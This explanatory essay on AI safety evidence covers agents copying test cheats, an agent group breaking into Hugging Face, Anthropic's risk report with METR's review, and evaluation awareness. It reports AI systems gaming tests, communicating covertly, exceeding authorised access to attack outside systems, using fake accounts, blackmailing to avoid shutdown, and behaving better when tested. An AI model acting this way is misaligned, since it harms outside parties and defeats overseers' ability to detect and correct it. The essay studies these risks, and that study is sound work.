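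| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate was 44% even with no cheat in view, far above the 7% for agents working alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions stating that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the sentence was absent and the record was empty. More than one change therefore contributed to the jump from 7% to 94%. In the tests with planted records, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 41 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model.

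Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission, but they can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

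Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true cheating rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting, since an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites.

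A made-up example shows why copying matters. If each agent cheats independently 7% of the time, a team of 16 has a 69% chance of producing at least one cheat in the first round. If the check accepts the cheat and 94% of the agents who see it copy it, about two-thirds of agents will cheat in the second round, on average. Rarer behaviour can spread in the same way in a larger group, because something that one agent in 1,000 does has a 70% chance of appearing at least once among 1,200 agents.

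To study spread over longer distances, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker causal evidence than the planted records, because most agents' exposure depended on what their neighbours chose to do. The result also varied between the two problems. On one, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. A third of the agents worked on the other problem, and none of them copied the planted cheater.

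All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and cheating on them harmed nobody. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are weak evidence of how often cheating arises in working groups. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which nobody planted a cheat. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the grader, and fraudulent proofs spread through a shared library.

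### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a much more serious case, a group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 10 and 13 July 2026. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate before the break-in.

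Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

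The agents appear to have wanted a passing score. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hoped to learn how to evade that check. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer, 89 in solutions to tasks and 21 in helping other agents. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check and would have accepted answers they already knew how to get.

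These counts are rough because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read and classify most of them. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, whereas METR thought information about the scorer was the more common main motive.

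Published evaluations had given little warning. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, found in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that almost no tests of agents in groups appeared in system cards, the safety documents developers publish with their models. Anderson also points out that researchers had warned in 2025 of such group behaviour.

OpenAI had already seen milder forms of this behaviour, although formal evaluations did not measure it. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced a security alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the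 evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

### Why the agents joined in

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run for the research model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about the role of training and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

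It is unclear how much the agents influenced one another. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Some changed their minds because of a message. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so when another told it to. But Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 or so that found the board may have been unusually willing to break rules.

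Answering this would require a comparison with similar agents that never had access to the board, which the incident doesn't provide. Vaid's experiments do include such a comparison, and they make peer influence a plausible part of the explanation. They don't show how large a part, because they used different models and tasks, and the rule that agents broke in them was much less serious. The incident proves that a group of agents can cause real harm that nobody directed, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. It took place without the safeguards of OpenAI's products, and the company found in a later test that its standard ChatGPT setup could reduce attempts to compromise systems more than 100-fold.

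Other evidence makes the incident look less like an isolated accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour across all major AI companies. Anderson recounts that the UK AI Security Institute had also seen instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across separate test runs. Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which its models reached the systems of outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

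That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but such a rate is hard to apply to a group. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one failure or as 700. The rule of three and similar calculations assume independent trials, and runs aren't independent when agents can influence one another. Even when they can't, copies of a model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their version of a project the same name. So if one such agent makes a mistake, most of the others may make it too.

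### Not yet tested, or impossible to test

A developer could reply that these failures only show a gap in testing that is now easy to fill. Vaid needed little more than ordinary access to commercial models. Anthropic has run groups of up to 80 agents on shared projects. It has also given three agents conflicting instructions for the same piece of software, and they sabotaged one another, in some cases with self-replicating malware. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement. Tests like this can expose a group failure and show which models handle it better.

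Developers have begun to adopt such tests, but only in part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eight weeks after the break-in, includes new evaluations of unintended communication between agents. In one, an agent finds a simulated message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

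This evaluation shows a single agent messages written in advance. Like Vaid's planted records, it measures how one agent responds to a group, but not how a group develops when every member can respond to the others. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements also miss communication between agents working for the same user, which it had noticed in internal testing. The test closely resembles the incident that prompted it, so Astra's result is good evidence that OpenAI has reduced that kind of failure, but weaker evidence about other kinds of group failure.

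Many group situations are therefore untested but testable. Before July, OpenAI could have run a test that combined impossible tasks, long running times and messages from other agents. Other situations are much harder to stage. The agents got as far as they did because real systems contained flaws that nobody knew about, and the designers of a simulated network can't deliberately include flaws they don't know exist. Giving agents access to real systems would solve that problem, but it would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. Stronger isolation reduces that risk, but it can also make it easier for the agents to recognise that they are being tested.

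Some situations don't exist yet, such as thousands of agents from several companies working together for months with control over money or infrastructure. Developers can test smaller groups for shorter periods, but they have to argue that the agents will behave the same way as the group grows and its circumstances change. Vaid's results are a reason to demand strong evidence for that argument, since a single sentence about how a check worked made cheating several times as common.

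## A claim that AI models are safe in high-stakes settings, and its review

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The report covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which only Anthropic uses. Anthropic rated the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the first threat in the report, as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary. Nobody has observed a model with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic extrapolated the rating from other evidence.

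### How Anthropic argues for a low risk

Anthropic lists eight ways a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them and so make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions in a major government.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. A misaligned computation need not be observable, so a model can be misaligned while its answers look harmless.

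Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it affects a broad range of inputs and would probably show up in training or tests. It may also be context-dependent, arising only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

expected harm = P(misalignment exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents

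| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would the company prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | The expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic reasons that these judgements would justify rating the eight listed dangers "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

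The judgements draw on several kinds of evidence, including behavioural testing, in which Anthropic gives a model opportunities to misbehave and records what it does. Anthropic found no severe, pervasive misalignment in these tests or in earlier models trained in similar ways. That is reassuring if models behave much the same outside the tests and training hasn't merely taught them to pass.

Anthropic also monitors how models behave in its own daily work. It argues that a model would need many attempts to do serious damage, that many of these attempts would be monitored, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. Researchers study the models' internal activity for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without saying so in its output. This helps only if current tools can read the relevant activity.

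The remaining evidence concerns the models' limits. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping revealing thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. Anthropic concluded that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the company's oversight.

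Much of the argument depends on the conclusion that models can't hide misbehaviour. If that is right, finding none is good evidence that there is little to find, but a model that can hide it may get past both the tests and the monitors. If a dangerously misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing the tests and an independent 10% chance of evading the monitors, its chance of doing both is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model is so good at hiding that it always does both, the total rises to about 6%.

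Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that they probably don't yet, but doubts the evidence, since a model able to hide its abilities could also hide them in the tests. He also questions the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. Those conditions could be common in high-stakes use and almost absent from tests.

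### METR's review

In October, METR, which had investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

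Outside evaluators can assess a model's limited capability more easily than its good intentions, because they can give it hard tasks and watch it fail. Relying as much on alignment training would require knowing how the model would act with opportunities it has never had, and relying on safeguards would require knowing how often they miss something.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

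A review of transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, which found three incidents in about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, overlooked some transcripts, and that staff later found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it covers only incidents that involved internet access and that Claude could recognise as serious.

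Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their agreement is not an independent measurement of the risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and they didn't have the wider access to information that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during publication.

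### Why an argument from incapacity expires

An argument from incapacity is the claim that a model is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. The argument has the advantage of not depending on the model's motives, but it applies only to models of limited ability, and developers are working to remove those limits.

Anthropic's first assessment of this kind was partly out of date when the company published it in late October. Anthropic (2025) focused on the risk as of early summer 2025 and covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which the company had already released. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

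METR's later work on a different threat, the automation of research and development, shows how quickly such limits can change. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR agreed because newer evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't do research on its own in the fields that mattered. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

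A month later, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It also misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and METR thought it probably could not automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

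How long an argument from incapacity lasts depends on how far the model is from the dangerous ability and how fast models are improving. Suppose a certain kind of sabotage would require a model to complete tasks eight times as long as it can manage now. The argument lasts 18 months if that length doubles every six months, but only nine if it doubles every three. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check that estimate.

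The margin is also uncertain. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it didn't use its full ability. Once models succeed on nearly all the available tasks, the tests no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

When developers can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, they have to rely on alignment and safeguards. Much of their evidence about alignment will come from models that couldn't have caused one. It is unclear whether good behaviour under those conditions predicts behaviour when a catastrophe is possible.

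### The general argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made this problem central to his writing on alignment. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, is concerned with AIs that could permanently disempower humanity if they chose to. He separates whether AIs will ever have that option from whether they would want to take it. Someone can doubt that they will have the option and still agree that, if they did, relying on their motives would be frightening. The difficulty is that developers have to establish those motives using situations where the option doesn't exist.

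The argument has four premises:

1. Tests must be safe to run, so a model that misbehaves in one must not be able to cause a catastrophe.
2. A model with real power to cause a catastrophe is in a different situation from a model in any safe test.
3. Good behaviour in safe tests need not carry over to that situation.
4. The first failure there may be irreversible, so developers may be unable to learn from it and try again.

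If all four are true, developers must correctly predict a model's behaviour in a kind of situation that they have never observed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare building a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back if something fails in space. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that good behaviour will fail to carry over, not just that it might, because developers train AIs without understanding or directly choosing the goals that result. Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Problem* that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

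The four premises imply that developers would be taking a risk they can't measure directly. Expecting extinction also requires believing that training will probably produce dangerous goals and that a superintelligent AI could act on them.

### Safe tests and realistic simulations

Recent tests show why safety limits what testers can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts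 to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI's cybersecurity tests no longer include internet access by default, which makes them safer but less like the conditions in which people use these models.

Simulations can recover some of the realism. A tester can invent a company, fill it with plausible emails and code, and give the model an apparent chance to do serious harm. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four kinds of failure in such simulations. Models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached whistleblowers. In the team's earlier simulations, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

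These results weaken the claim that safe tests can't reveal how models behave when the stakes seem high. A failure in a realistic simulation is strong evidence that the model has a problem, even if it doesn't show how common the problem is. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may behave well everywhere, the simulation may have lacked some feature that matters, or the model may have recognised the simulation.

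### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. Weather forecasting doesn't have this problem, because a storm does not react to being forecast, though a weather model may still extrapolate badly.

Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real interaction about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. Also in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from automated behavioural tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some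 cases.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% of standard tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. As a worst case, suppose a model with that ability never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. It would misbehave in about 0.01% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations, or 86 times as often. These measurements don't show that GPT-5.2 does this. It classified the transcripts because the researchers asked it to, and a model can recognise a test without behaving differently.

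It is often hard to tell whether a model does well on a test because it behaves well or because it recognises the test. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models knowing they were being evaluated. Either would produce good results, so more tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

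Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment, but lists as a limitation of its report that such awareness may be more widespread than it believes. METR (2026) had warned in March, in a review of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6, that evaluation awareness might weaken the assessment. Mowshowitz points out that the effect on dangerous models matters more than the average effect. Dangerous models have much more reason than well-meaning ones to behave differently in a test, so the tests are least reliable for detecting them.

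Models can also mistake a real system for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. If tests were indistinguishable from reality, a model would have less opportunity to behave well only for testers, but it might still treat a real system as a harmless exercise.

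### Whether good behaviour carries over

The third premise is only that good behaviour need not carry over to new situations, and one could object that it usually does. Developers train models on a vast range of situations, and the models handle many new ones as intended. Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic).

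Subramani (2026) holds a similar combination of views in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* He gives about a 90% chance that current AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that this will remain true up to early superintelligence. Even then, he tentatively believes that the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment would exceed 10%, because of the tiny minority of other inputs.

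Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he expects most of the risk to come from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether people in slavery also do what is intended of them in the vast majority of situations. The comparison suggests that a long record of obedience can be weak evidence of willingness, because someone with no realistic chance of escape may have the same record as someone who obeys willingly.

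Carlsmith proposes studying how models generalise between situations that are all safe. Researchers could train a model on some of them, predict how it will behave in others that differ in important ways, and check the predictions, much as Sun and colleagues withheld strong cyclones from a weather model. If the predictions held across larger and larger differences, developers would have better grounds for confidence about the dangerous situations. The approach also requires that the models aren't faking good behaviour during the experiments, which developers would have to establish separately.

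Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. Broad training is a reason to expect good behaviour in most new situations, but nobody has yet shown how far beyond those situations that expectation holds.

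### Gradually rising stakes

The jump from safe tests to dangerous situations may also be smaller than the argument implies. An agent can manage a small budget before a large one, or one company server before the whole network. Each step provides evidence about the next, and early failures do limited damage.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", see the incidents of 2026 as support for this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they observe that the misbehaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. There had also been milder signs before the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful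 actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and it had described both in earlier safety documents.

Small-scale trials are good for finding failures like these, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a task will probably also do so when little is at stake. They are much less useful against a model that waits for a good opportunity. Suppose a model would act against its developers only if it had at least an 80% chance of success. It would behave well in trials where its chance was 1%, 10% or 40%, so those trials would not show what it does at 80%. Pfister and Bühlmann's method for extending a curve beyond the data has the same weakness, because it assumes there is no threshold just outside the observed range.

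Anthropic's findings on covert capabilities also provide an argument from incapacity, since they are evidence that its July models could not carry out such a strategy, or at least not well.

Capabilities may also increase in large steps. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies relevant to misalignment might change suddenly with scale. If a new model is much more capable than the last, its developers may skip several of the intermediate situations they had hoped to learn from.

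Finally, a warning helps only if people recognise it and act on it in time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company did not begin to disclose this until late July. The full seriousness of what had happened became clear only in August. Warning signs appeared early, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, but OpenAI let the evaluations continue after its staff had noticed some of these signs.

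### Defences outside the model

The fourth premise, that the first failure may be irreversible, depends on the systems around the model as well as on the model. A bank that can reverse a payment, or a company that can restore its files from a backup, can recover from a failure and learn from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extra investment in controlling agents is more likely to be effective than extra investment in alignment. They say that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They recommend identifying specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and building defences against each. They also argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

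This is a strong reply for present systems. Nobody has to predict how a model will behave with power it has never had, because the defences are meant to work even if it behaves badly. Developers and governments can also test many of these defences without an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, for example by hiring people to attack a network or by practising the response to an outbreak.

It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who have in mind an AI that surpasses humans at every relevant skill, including finding ways through defences that humans designed. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they are discussing different systems, and partly about how soon the more powerful ones will exist. Kapoor and Narayanan are only cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities, and think this will require the right investments and policies. They concede that they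 were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

Outside defences work best against damage that people can detect and repair, as they did after the cyber incidents of 2026. They are less effective when the damage spreads before anyone notices or when nobody can undo it, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen. For such harms, a developer would still need good evidence about how the model behaves when it has the chance to cause them.
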